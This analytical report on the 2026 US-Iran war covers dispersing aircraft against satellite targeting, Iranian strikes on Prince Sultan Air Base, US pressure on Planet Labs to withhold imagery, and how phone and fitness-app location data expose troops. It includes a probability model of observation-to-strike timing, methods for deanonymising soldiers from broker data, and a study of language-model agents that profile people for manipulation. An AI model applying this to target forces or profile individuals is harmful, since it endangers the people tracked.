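Refuelling tankers are harder to disperse than fighters. Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute told Breaking Defense that tankers need large fuel stores and long runways to take off fully loaded, which rules out many airfields that a fighter could use. Fighters scattered over a dozen small airfields still depend on tankers, and an attacker can target the tankers at the few large bases where they have to gather.

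### Whether the Air Force used it against Iran

The Air Force had one apparent success with dispersal before the 2026 war. In June 2025, as it prepared to strike Iran's nuclear sites, satellite images showed combat aircraft leaving Al Udeid, the large American base in Qatar. Iran fired missiles at the base on 23 June. Patriot crews intercepted 13 of them, and the attack caused no casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘What ACE Is All About’*. The article quotes a former Air Force official who said this was what Agile Combat Employment (ACE) is about. But it was an easy test. President Trump said Iran had given advance warning, and emptying a base for one expected attack is much simpler than fighting from scattered airfields for months. Anyone with access to the images could also see the aircraft leave, and a rival might misread such a departure as preparation for an attack.

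Public evidence on whether American forces dispersed their aircraft in 2026 is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that commanders had "maxed out" their defences before the war, including through "dispersement". The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces were using as many as 15 to 20 bases in the region, and some bombers flew from the United Kingdom. But Breaking Defense found it unclear whether the Air Force was applying Agile Combat Employment (ACE), and the command responsible for air operations did not answer its questions. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security said that the Air Force in the Gulf has historically put large mixed wings at single bases, "essentially the opposite of what ACE calls for".

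There is good evidence that the Americans spread their forces over many bases and emptied some of the most exposed ones, but much less that they kept moving aircraft from base to base, which is the part of ACE meant to defeat satellite observation.

### The strike on Prince Sultan Air Base

Prince Sultan Air Base, outside Riyadh, hosted many of the aircraft that were hardest to replace. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that an Iranian attack on 13 March damaged five KC-135 tankers on the base's flight line. Iran attacked again on 27 March, reportedly with six ballistic missiles and 29 drones (NDTV). The second attack injured more than ten service members and damaged more tankers and an E-3 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Key E-3 AWACS Damaged in Iranian Attack on Saudi Air Base*). Two days before that attack, the head of Central Command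 had said that Iranian launches were down by more than 90% since the start of the war.

Central Command declined to comment on the E-3, but the evidence that Iran destroyed it is strong. In *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike*, Rogoway (2026) reports that photographs taken on the ground show the aircraft's rear fuselage burned out, and that its serial number identifies it. Open-source analysts matched the photographs to a place on the base. Iran then released satellite images of the aircraft on the taxiway before and after the attack, and these agreed with the ground photographs.

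Flight-tracking data showed six E-3s at the base before the strike, one fewer than MizarVision had counted in February. The Air Force owned only 16, and about 56% were fit to fly at any given time in fiscal 2024. It had put more than a third of the fleet at a single base within Iran's range.

Accounts differ on how well the crews had dispersed the aircraft within the base. Rogoway describes satellite images from earlier in the war that show the E-3s on isolated taxiways, away from the aircraft on the main apron, and thinks crews may well have moved them around. But journalists at the Washington Post found that the E-3 Iran destroyed had repeatedly parked in the same spot on an unprotected taxiway. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, is harsher, saying that the aircraft Iran hit during the war stood wingtip to wingtip in parking spots the Americans had used for decades (Roza, 2026,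 *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*).

These accounts can all be true if Cancian mainly meant the tankers. Parking aircraft far apart stops one warhead from destroying two of them. That may be why Iran destroyed only one of the six E-3s, although NPR reported damage to a second. Dispersal does not protect an aircraft that Iran has singled out if the aircraft keeps returning to the same place.

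### How often an aircraft has to move

A simple model shows what moving can achieve. Suppose an aircraft stays in one spot for T hours, and a satellite photographs it once, at a random moment during the stay. A weapon arrives L hours after the photograph, so L is the observation-to-strike time. The aircraft is still there only if the satellite took the photograph during the first T − L hours of the stay. The chance of that is:

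P = (T − L) / T = 1 − L/T

If L is greater than T, the chance is zero.

| Length of stay (T) | Observation-to-strike time (L) | Chance the aircraft is still there |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 50% |
| 12 hours | 1 hour | about 92% |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 50% |

An opponent who cuts L from six hours to one raises the chance from 50% to about 92%. To bring it back to 50%, the crew has to move the aircraft every two hours instead of every 12, which for six E-3s means 72 moves a day instead of 12. Some moves could be short, because towing an aircraft to another taxiway can defeat a weapon aimed at fixed coordinates. But mechanics need time to work on an old aircraft, and no ground crew could keep up that pace for a month.

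AI shortens only part of L, which includes the time needed to send the image to the ground, analyse it, approve the strike, prepare the weapon and fly it to the target. If analysis takes four of the six hours and software reduces that to a few minutes, L falls to about two hours and the chance rises from 50% to 83%. Improving the software further would then gain the attacker almost nothing.

The model assumes one photograph per stay, which can understate the risk to the aircraft. If satellites pass every six hours, the first photograph comes within six hours of the aircraft's arrival. If L is also six hours, a weapon fired after that photograph arrives within the 12-hour stay, so the chance of it arriving before the aircraft leaves rises from 50% to 100%. A shorter revisit time can therefore help the attacker as much as faster analysis does.

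The model also assumes that the aircraft does not come back. If an E-3 spends half of every day on the same taxiway, a missile that arrives at a random time has a 50% chance of finding it there, even if the photograph is a week old. An attacker who learns the crew's schedule can do better. Hegseth told reporters that a basic military principle is not to "set patterns", but the E-3's crew apparently did not follow it.

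### The count of 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment

The most thorough public survey of the damage is by the Washington Post, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*. The journalists found that Iran had damaged or destroyed 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites between the start of the war and 14 April. More than half of the damage was at the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and three bases in Kuwait.

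Because American suppliers were withholding their images, the journalists started with 128 that Iranian media had published. They confirmed 109 by comparing them with images from Planet Labs and lower-resolution European ones, and excluded the other 19 as inconclusive. In a separate search of Planet's images, they found ten damaged structures that the Iranian images did not show. Two outside specialists in satellite imagery checked the analysis.

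The total is probably too low. When the journalists had no sharp image of their own to compare, they counted one structure even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several. They also excluded sites that American forces do not operate, such as allied radars. But the total overstates the military harm. Iran hit some buildings after the troops had left, and Cancian suggested that American crews may have let missiles through to save interceptors, or made empty sites look occupied so that Iran would waste weapons on them.

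Cancian also concluded that the attacks were precise, because he saw "no random craters indicating misses". That inference needs some caution because Iranian media chose which pictures to publish and had little reason to include one of a missile that landed in the desert.

About 95% of the items on the journalists' list are structures, but this does not show that dispersal saved the aircraft. Satellites can miss light damage, and crews can tow a damaged aircraft away before the next pass. The list includes one tanker at Prince Sultan, where officials had already confirmed damage to five.

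The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is a better source for aircraft. It lists 81 lost or damaged up to early October, 49 of them drones. Of the 32 crewed aircraft, Iran hit at least 15 on the ground: five tankers, the E-3, eight F-15s and an A-10 attack aircraft. The others include three fighters shot down by friendly fire and several aircraft that American forces themselves destroyed during rescue operations. The number hit on the ground is probably higher, since the list leaves out the tankers damaged on 27 March.

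### What dispersal cannot save

A building stays in place, so in the model T has no limit and the chance of finding it is 100%, however slowly the attacker works. Iran could have planned these strikes months ahead using old pictures. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the Washington Post that American plans had underestimated how much Iran already knew about fixed sites. AI adds little to such an attack, except perhaps in checking the damage afterwards.

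American commanders have run air campaigns across the region from the air operations centre in Qatar. Iran hit the centre directly and severely damaged it, according to Gordon (2026) in *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran*. Iran also struck radars and satellite communications terminals. In August a senior American general said the protection of space equipment on bases would have to "evolve", according to Novelly (2026) in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*.

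Commanders can still move the people and the work, as when the Fifth Fleet's headquarters staff relocated from Bahrain to Tampa, Florida. Crews can also relocate missile defence radars, but this takes much longer than moving a fighter.

Aircraft also depend on fixed sites, which limits how much dispersal can protect them. Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) points out that an attacker can ground undamaged fighters by cratering the runways and burning the fuel.

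### The dispute over parked aircraft

Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that dispersal under ACE "should significantly reduce" losses, and that frequent moves were feasible because Iran's daily salvos were "relatively modest". Clayton Swope, an aerospace security specialist at CSIS, argued in effect that satellites and AI have taken away much of dispersal's advantage. "If it is sitting on the ground, it can be found," he wrote, concluding that layered air defences must accompany any dispersal.

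Swope is largely right about finding aircraft, but an attacker also has to hit them before they leave. Whether it can depends on L, the time from sighting to strike, and no public source gives a reliable figure for Iran. If Iran needed six hours, moving the aircraft twice a day would have halved its chances of hitting them. If it needed 20 minutes, hardly any practical schedule would have helped.

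The loss of the E-3 is evidence against spacing aircraft out and leaving them there, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the aircraft seems to have been in a predictable place. Swope himself acknowledged that the hit could have been a coincidence, and an attack with 35 missiles and drones could have covered several taxiways. Pettyjohn's view still stands after the Iran war, mostly because the Air Force doesn't appear to have tried what she recommends.

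Her argument is weaker against China, so a doctrine designed for use against China may work better against Iran. The argument relies on Iran having few weapons to fire each day, whereas an opponent with enough missiles can strike every airfield within reach without knowing which ones hold aircraft. Walton had warned in 2025 that China's satellites could also detect where aircraft disperse to. In war games about Taiwan that Cancian described to Roza, 90% of American aircraft losses happened on the ground.

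### Shelters, decoys and air defence

Walton calls the Air Force's approach "dispersion-heavy, hardening-light" and wants it to build more hardened shelters, which are reinforced concrete hangars. Ravi Chaudhary, the former Air Force official who praised the 2025 dispersal, says a shelter for one aircraft costs more than $300 million. Walton points to Kunsan Air Base in South Korea, where a project begun in 2017 built ten for about $30 million, or $3 million each. Walton's figure is more convincing because it comes from a finished project. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that American equipment losses up to 1 August were between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion. At the Kunsan price, even the lower estimate would pay for more than 600 shelters.

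General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2023 that he was "not a big fan" of hardening. He argued that precision weapons can destroy shelters, as American weapons did in Iraq in 2003. This is a good objection when the attacker has large, accurate missiles, but many of Iran's weapons were drones with small warheads. A shelter also stops fragments from a near miss, and its roof keeps satellites from seeing whether an aircraft is inside. An E-3, though, is the size of an airliner and would not fit in a shelter built for a fighter. The shelters that Central Command recently requested from industry are not meant for aircraft.

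Pettyjohn also recommends camouflage and decoys. If each real aircraft is parked with two decoys that an image analyst cannot distinguish from it, the attacker needs three weapons to be sure of aiming at the real one. The benefit disappears if the decoys never move while the real aircraft flies every day.

Air defence can protect buildings as well as aircraft, but interceptors are scarce. CSIS estimated that American forces had fired at least 190 THAAD and 1,060 Patriot interceptors by 8 April, or 53% and 43% of their pre-war stocks. Dispersal makes the shortage worse because each additional airfield needs its own battery or goes without one. At least one Air Force research paper, listed in Air University's *Epic Fury*, addresses the defence of dispersed sites.

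### Basing changes since the war began

The largest change has been a move west. Abrams, in *Rising U.S. Casualties in the Iran War Should Force a Rethink*, reports that dozens of American aircraft moved to Ben Gurion Airport and Ramon Air Base in Israel, while others used bases in Jordan. Al Udeid is about 170 miles from Iran, and Abrams puts Israel about 1,100 miles away. Distance helps most against slow weapons. A drone flying at 115 miles an hour, roughly the speed of Iran's Shaheds, needs an hour and a half to cover 170 miles and more than nine hours to cover 1,100. For an aircraft that stays 12 hours, the longer flight time alone would reduce the chance of a hit from 88% to about 20%. A ballistic missile covers either distance in minutes, so moving farther away gives little protection beyond some extra warning.

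Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan became an American air hub and a frequent target, and an attack in mid-July killed three service members, according to Michigan Public (2026). Iran fired about 20 ballistic missiles at the base on the night of 8 September, according to an estimate in the Washington Examiner's *Iranian ballistic missiles hit US aircraft at Jordanian air base* (2026). The missiles lightly damaged about eight F-15s and tore a wing off an A-10. The F-15s returned to service, The Aviationist (2026) reported. Damage to so many fighters in one night suggests that they were parked fairly close together. Moving to a few distant bases can leave aircraft more crowded than before, which may be why Abrams recommends several new locations rather than one.

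In August the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was considering a smaller presence in the Gulf after the war. *US weighs shrinking military footprint in Middle East after Iran batters bases* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that some officials saw a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to rethink the damaged bases instead of rebuilding them. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon weighs scaling back US military presence in Gulf* quotes a source who said that Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, supports discussing a move west. A proposal to put some forces in Israel has met objections in Washington over Israeli espionage. Other host countries may fear that a base would attract attacks, and construction is expensive. Qatar spent $1 billion to $2 billion building Al Udeid and has spent more than $6 billion on it since.

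## Withholding commercial satellite images during the Iran war

Dispersal makes an opponent's images out of date. Delaying the release of images can have a similar effect, and the United States tried this in 2026. Planet Labs, whose more than 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, first delayed its images of the Middle East and then withheld them indefinitely at the US government's request. Vantor, the other major American operator, restricted access under its own rules. The delays probably gave some protection to forces that move. The indefinite hold is harder to defend, because Iran had other sources, which the people checking both sides' claims often lacked.

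### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

Customers of the US satellite firm Planet can normally see an image within hours, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). On 6 March, a week into the war, the company said it would delay new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. On 9 March it told customers that it was extending the delay to 14 days and adding all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government, but its spokesperson said the decision was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", as quoted in Briefly's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

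On 4 April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery", and the company backdated its own hold to 9 March. Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It could still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest, and images from outside the designated area were unaffected (The Wire, 2026). Under the 14-day rule, customers should by then have had pictures taken up to 21 March, so the backdating cut off access to nearly two weeks of pictures that were 14 to 26 days old.

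Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. Its controls can limit who orders new images, or buys existing ones, of places where American and allied forces are operating or that adversaries are targeting. Vantor's account seems to conflict with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Perhaps officials saw no need to ask a company that already had limits.

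Planet's satellites kept taking pictures throughout. The company ran the images through security filters before customers received them, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), and opened the archive in early July. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that the release contained roughly 250,000 high-resolution images.

Some restrictions outlasted the July release. On 6 October, the image reseller Apollo Mapping told clients in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones for which it could not deliver images had "shrunk significantly". Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), published on 29 November, relays a New York Times opinion piece by the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, who found that Planet had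 only partly restored access to the region.

### A request instead of an order

Since 1992, CJR explains, every American company that operates an imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. These licences have included a provision called shutter control, which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security. Because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it largely avoids the constitutional protection against censorship before publication. The government has never formally used this power.

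In 2020 the government narrowed this power. It acknowledged that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data, and promised to apply any restriction only to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An order covering most of the Middle East with no end date would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But the promise seems to cover only government orders, not requests that companies agree to follow. When the government makes a request instead, critics also have no formal order to challenge in court.

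Planet was formally free to refuse. But Ballinger points out that the US government is the satellite companies' largest customer, and defence and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. Rudich (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, reports that some operators get as much as 59% of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies. That figure is third-hand, from a Russian-language summary of another outlet's report on a New York Times investigation, but even half that share would make refusing expensive.

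The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. If the plan ties contracts to restrictions, officials may have even less need for shutter control.

### Earlier restrictions

Governments and companies had restricted images before 2026, by several different methods:

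| Date and place | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001, Afghanistan | The Pentagon | Bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution |
| From October 2023, Gaza | Planet and Maxar (now Vantor) | Limited or delayed the release of images |
| May 2024, Ukraine | The Ukrainian government | Signed a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory |
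| 2025, Ukraine | The US government | Temporarily cut Ukraine off from unclassified images that Washington had bought |

The 2001 purchase was the simplest of these and the hardest to repeat. The Pentagon needed only one contract because there was only one satellite to buy, and no rival seller could fill the gap. By 2026, a buyer would have had to outbid every customer of every operator, including Chinese operators that had no reason to cooperate.

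Ukraine's 2024 agreement is the easiest to justify because the country was under attack and asked companies not to sell images of its own territory that Russia might exploit. In 2025, by contrast, Ukraine itself lost access to images it was using in the war, after President Trump had paused intelligence and aid. That restriction had little to do with operational security, but other governments learned from it that their access to American images depended on relations with Washington.

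Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were "business as usual" and that the only difference was that the public knew. He has a point about the methods, but CJR describes the scope and duration of the limits as unprecedented.

### What a delay can protect

The value of a delay depends on how long the target stays put. The table gives the chance that a target is still where the image shows it when the image goes on sale. It uses the same movement model as for dispersed aircraft and counts only the time before sale.

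| Target and length of stay | Image released after 6 hours | After 96 hours | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 12 hours | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Air defence battery, 7 days | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| Large radar, 60 days | over 99% | 93% | 77% |
| Building, permanent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first 96-hour delay was already long enough to protect aircraft. Lengthening it to 14 days made sense for air defence batteries, which often stay in one place for a week. Either delay also removes most of the advantage of fast software, because saving four hours of analysis hardly matters when the image is at least four days old.

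Buildings gain nothing, since customers could still get pictures taken before 9 March.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, therefore objected only to the last step. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. "I'm not sure that the indefinite hold does." He is mostly right, but he leaves out two military uses of old pictures. A series of them can reveal habits, such as how the E-3 that Iran destroyed had repeatedly parked on the same taxiway. They can also show an attacker which of its strikes failed and therefore which radar to hit again.

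Both uses matter only if Iran couldn't get such pictures elsewhere, but it apparently could. Iran destroyed the E-3 on 27 March, while Planet's 14-day delay was in force. By then Iran reportedly had its own Chinese-built satellite. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Russia also helped, according to SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026).

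So withholding the images probably had only a small benefit. No other commercial fleet photographs the same ground as often as Planet's, so its pictures could have filled gaps in Iran's own coverage. Planet said it was worried about "uncontrolled distribution". Nobody can count the attacks Iran might have made with better pictures, so outsiders would find it hard to prove or disprove the case for the policy.

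### How journalists worked around the gap

Kelevitch (2026) notes in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the war's most quoted number, the Washington Post's count of damage at American bases, came from photographs "the enemy published". Evan Hill, one of the Post's reporters, said his team would normally have used recent images from American vendors, which would have let them be more precise and fully confident that the pictures were genuine.

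Reporters also used Copernicus, the European Union programme that provides the free Sentinel images. The New York Times used the images to show the extent of Israel's demolition of towns in southern Lebanon. Bloomberg found tankers that were probably loading at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and Reuters identified a suspected oil spill nearby that covered dozens of square kilometres. The investigative group Bellingcat mapped damage across Iran and the Gulf with a tool that uses data from Sentinel-1, the programme's radar satellite.

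For New Lines Magazine, Chris Osieck and his colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. They used weather satellite data to model the smoke plumes and the wind, then combined the results with social media footage they had geolocated. Where they needed sharper pictures, the magazine bought them from Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image.

These substitutes work best for large objects that don't move. The sharpest Sentinel-2 images have pixels ten metres across, so a fighter jet covers about two of them. A flattened neighbourhood is easy to see at that scale, but it is often hard to tell what kind of buildings stood there. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a tool from 2023 that combines European images with sharper American ones to track destruction in Gaza. Without the American images,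 its users have trouble telling what a destroyed building was or what weapon hit it.

Bellingcat had also relied on Planet's frequent coverage to follow ships that smuggle stolen grain and often hide or falsify their transponder data. Images bought occasionally from Airbus are a poor replacement for daily ones when tracking a moving ship.

### Protecting troops or hiding damage

Early in the war, commercial images had embarrassed the US government. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people, most of them children. Journalists used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. President Trump denied responsibility, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". According to GIJN's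 *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Other images showed more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted.

The official reason for the hold is that Iran could use commercial images to find and attack American forces, a fear that members of Congress shared. Critics think the hold had another purpose. Lair guessed that the reason was "embarrassing things that open-source information revealed." Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who co-founded the non-profit satellite initiative Common Space, said he would like to believe the purpose was to protect troops, but the administration's record had persuaded him otherwise.

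The areas covered by the restrictions are the best public evidence about motive, but that evidence is mixed. Rudich lists gaps at Edwards Air Force Base in California and in Djibouti, Cyprus and Crete. American or British forces have bases in all of these places, which fits the official explanation. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the United States officially has no troops. Israeli forces were operating in both places, and Planet's stated aim included protecting allied personnel, but the same images also show what those forces destroyed.

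The hold on images of Iran is harder to explain as troop protection. Iran can see a ruined school in one of its own towns without satellite images, and a picture of the school doesn't reveal any American position. Rescue missions for downed aircrew are an exception, and Michigan Public reported that Planet announced the indefinite hold the day after a plane went down. A rescue mission might justify a short, local restriction.

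Withholding all images also hides military successes. Pictures that Planet released in July showed destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, and an analyst at the defence publisher Janes called the damage consistent with American and Israeli accounts. An administration that cared only about flattering pictures would have wanted these released sooner. Vantor's releases were more selective. Most of the pictures it gave the media before its releases stopped in March showed damage to Iranian sites, and one of its executives wrote that widely available images make it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening".

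The restrictions made independent checks slower and less certain. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that verification matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while accounts of it are still in dispute. Even Planet's first delay, 96 hours, was longer than that. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more carefully. Other evidence was also scarce, because Iran had cut off most internet access and Gulf governments were detaining people over images of Iranian attacks.

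The shortage lasted for months. In late November, Columbro (2026) wrote in *Se si spengono i satelliti* that newspapers had been getting fewer and poorer satellite images since the war began. Abdel-Ghani describes harms outside journalism, including weaker monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme and less information about the needs of displaced people. Some business-intelligence clients were reportedly furious at the sudden change in March, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*.

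A narrower policy could have avoided much of this. A 24-hour delay would protect an aircraft that moves every 12 hours and still leave investigators two of Strick's three days. Planet could have released images of civilian sites in Iran immediately and kept the longer delay for bases. Its public-interest exemption allowed this in principle, but left the decision to Planet, which depends on government contracts.

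### The incentive to own a satellite

Restrictions give foreign customers a reason to find another supplier. After Washington cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images in 2025, companies such as Vantor saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data. Some experts expect the 2026 restrictions to push more buyers towards operators outside the United States. If that happens, American pressure would affect a smaller share of the market in the next war, and withholding images would protect troops even less.

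The Gulf states have a particular reason to seek other sources of satellite images, since they lost access to recent American images of attacks on their own territory. On 7 August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan. Kelevitch points out that Turkey brings imaging satellites to the partnership. One of them, Göktürk-1, takes images with pixels 0.7 metres across, fine enough to make out an aircraft. But it passes over the same place in Turkey only about every two days, too seldom to follow aircraft that move daily. Kelevitch argues that such arrangements fall short of independence, because a Saudi commander who relied on Turkish satellites would need Ankara's cooperation instead of Washington's.

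Greer's Common Space wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. It is looking for a legal base outside American control and non-government funding, to keep the satellite out of reach of requests like the one Planet received. The project would also need its own safeguards, because images detailed enough to document a bombed school can also reveal a parked tanker.

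## Phones, fitness apps and purchased location data

A government can ask satellite companies to withhold images, but soldiers' phones also record their locations, and some of that data is for sale. In April 2026, U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) told Congress that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or surveil its personnel in the Middle East.

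Armed forces have tried to stop location leaks with phone settings, bans and limits on what data brokers may sell. These measures have had limited success, because a few carelessly used phones can give away a large unit and because soldiers need phones for work as well as calling home.

### What Central Command confirmed

In a letter of 28 May published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), 14 members of Congress from both parties wrote that the Pentagon had confirmed that foreign adversaries were using the data to target troops in war zones. That claim goes further than CENTCOM's own answer, because a threat report can be wrong and "target or surveil" could mean that an adversary only watched. CENTCOM evidently took the reports seriously, since it passed them to the people who protect its forces, but it named no country and linked no attack to the data.

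Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, considers Iran the most likely suspect because it was fighting the war, with China and Russia as the alternatives. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) provides some support for this. An unnamed American official told the newspaper that they believed actors linked to Iran had used advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan, reportedly to identify hotels housing American government staff and contractors. Another American official said that any claim that data tracking played a significant role in attacks was "a departure from the facts". Both officials could be right if Iran tracked phones but chose most of its targets in other ways.

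The newspaper also obtained records of attempts to track phones through SS7, an old signalling system that phone networks use to find roaming customers. An operator with access to SS7 can request a phone's rough location. The records show that Middle Eastern networks blocked a wave of such requests just before the war and in its first days. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab, a cyber security watchdog, linked at least some of them to an Iranian mobile operator. This is better evidence of who was trying to locate phones, but it concerns access to phone networks, not purchased data. It also doesn't show what Iran learned from any requests that succeeded.

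The United States moved personnel into hotels to protect them, and a missile then hit the Crowne Plaza in Manama, Bahrain. A public spending database listed the hotel's contracts to provide lodging and laundry for the Defense Department, and some deployed personnel had posted hotel reviews and Facebook updates. An opponent could have found the building without phone data, so it is hard to say which clue mattered. Phones are still a risk, because people who leave a base under satellite surveillance usually take their phones with them.

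### How phone locations reach the market

A weather or dating app asks for permission to use the phone's location. The app often contains code from advertising or analytics companies, which receive the coordinates together with the phone's advertising ID, a number that lets them recognise the same device in different apps. Advertising auctions also expose data. When an app has space for an advertisement, an exchange sends a description of the device to many potential bidders, including those who lose the auction. Brokers combine data from several such sources and sell the result.

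Buyers face few checks. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm on data and security, described one test purchase at an October 2025 hearing, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Threats and Challenges Posed to DOD Personnel and Operations from Adversarial Access* (2026). With Pentagon funding, his team set up websites in the United States and Singapore and approached American brokers. The team bought health, financial and other data on thousands of active-duty service members for as little as 12 cents a person, and could limit the purchase to bases known to house special operations forces.

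Location files usually carry an advertising ID instead of a name, but this does little to protect anyone with a regular routine. If 1,000 phones spend the day at a base and the night scattered among 20,000 homes, most will be the only phone that travels between the base and a particular home. The address can then lead to a name. Changing the ID doesn't help for long, because the phone still returns to the same address. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the locations and times less precise did little to prevent this.

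An opponent may be able to find a unit without knowing any names. In 2024 journalists obtained a free sample from an American broker, containing 3 billion data points from 11 million devices. According to Senator Ron Wyden's office, they found that 12,313 of the devices had apparently been in or around at least 11 military bases in Germany, and they tracked some of the devices when they left. American commanders had known of the danger since at least 2016, when a contractor showed special operations officers that purchased data could be used to track phones from their home bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria. American and allied forces were reportedly using the factory as a staging area.

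### Strava and later fitness-app cases

Even data with no device IDs can reveal a base. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' combined runs and rides. Two months later an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that it showed military bases. In large cities the tracks merged into a blur, but in rural Afghanistan and Syria hardly anyone except foreign soldiers used the app, so their jogging routes stood out against a dark background. Many of the bases were already known, but the map also showed the paths people used inside and around them.

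The map showed only past activity and combined everyone's tracks. Public profiles on the same app can be more revealing because they show one person's dated routes. In 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde used such profiles to follow the bodyguards of several presidents, including the US and French presidents, and learn where the presidents would stay. In July 2023 a gunman in Krasnodar killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander who had posted his runs on Strava, including runs in the park where he died. Nobody has shown publicly that the killer used the app, and surveillance on foot could also have revealed that he ran there.

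In August 2018, the Pentagon responded to the heat map by banning location features on phones, watches and fitness trackers in operational areas. It let commanders decide whether to allow them elsewhere. The 2026 threat reports came almost eight years after the ban.

### The Makiivka strike

Just after midnight on 1 January 2023, Ukrainian rockets destroyed a vocational school housing newly mobilised Russian soldiers in Makiivka, in Russian-occupied eastern Ukraine. Russia eventually acknowledged 89 deaths, while Ukraine claimed about 400. Within days a Russian general, Sergei Sevryukov, said the main cause was that many soldiers had switched on and used their phones within range of enemy weapons, despite a ban.

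Many Russian commentators rejected this. Semyon Pegov, a prominent military blogger, saw it as an attempt to spread the blame and argued that drones or a local informant could have found the school. Igor Girkin, who once commanded Russian-backed forces in the region, said officers had kept ammunition in the same building. British military intelligence also thought it a realistic possibility that ammunition stored nearby had exploded.

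Phones might explain how Ukraine found the school, but so many soldiers died there because officers had put hundreds of men in one building within rocket range, perhaps beside explosives. The phone theory is plausible, since hundreds of unfamiliar phones at one school would be a strong clue, although neighbours would have noticed the men too. Russia put the strike at one minute past midnight, which is too soon for New Year calls made at midnight to have guided it, though calls over the preceding days could have. Ukraine has not published how it found the target, and Sevryukov had an obvious reason to blame the soldiers instead of their commanders.

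### What AI can learn from posts and photographs

Software can process coordinates easily, but a person used to have to read posts and work out what they implied. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) built a system of cooperating language-model agents to do this and tested it on real participants' public posts. One stage extracts stated facts from several platforms. Another infers things a participant never disclosed, such as habits or access to an organisation. A third predicts which personalised approaches would appeal to the person most.

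The extraction stage achieved an F1 score of 97.3%, which means it made few errors and missed few of the available facts. The inferences scored an average of 4.73 out of 5, and the predicted rankings matched the participants' actual choices significantly better than chance. The cost was negligible. The experiment concerned fraud and manipulation, and finding a military unit would require more than accurate profiles. But an opponent could use the same methods to identify which of a thousand accounts belong to a unit's soldiers and their relatives.

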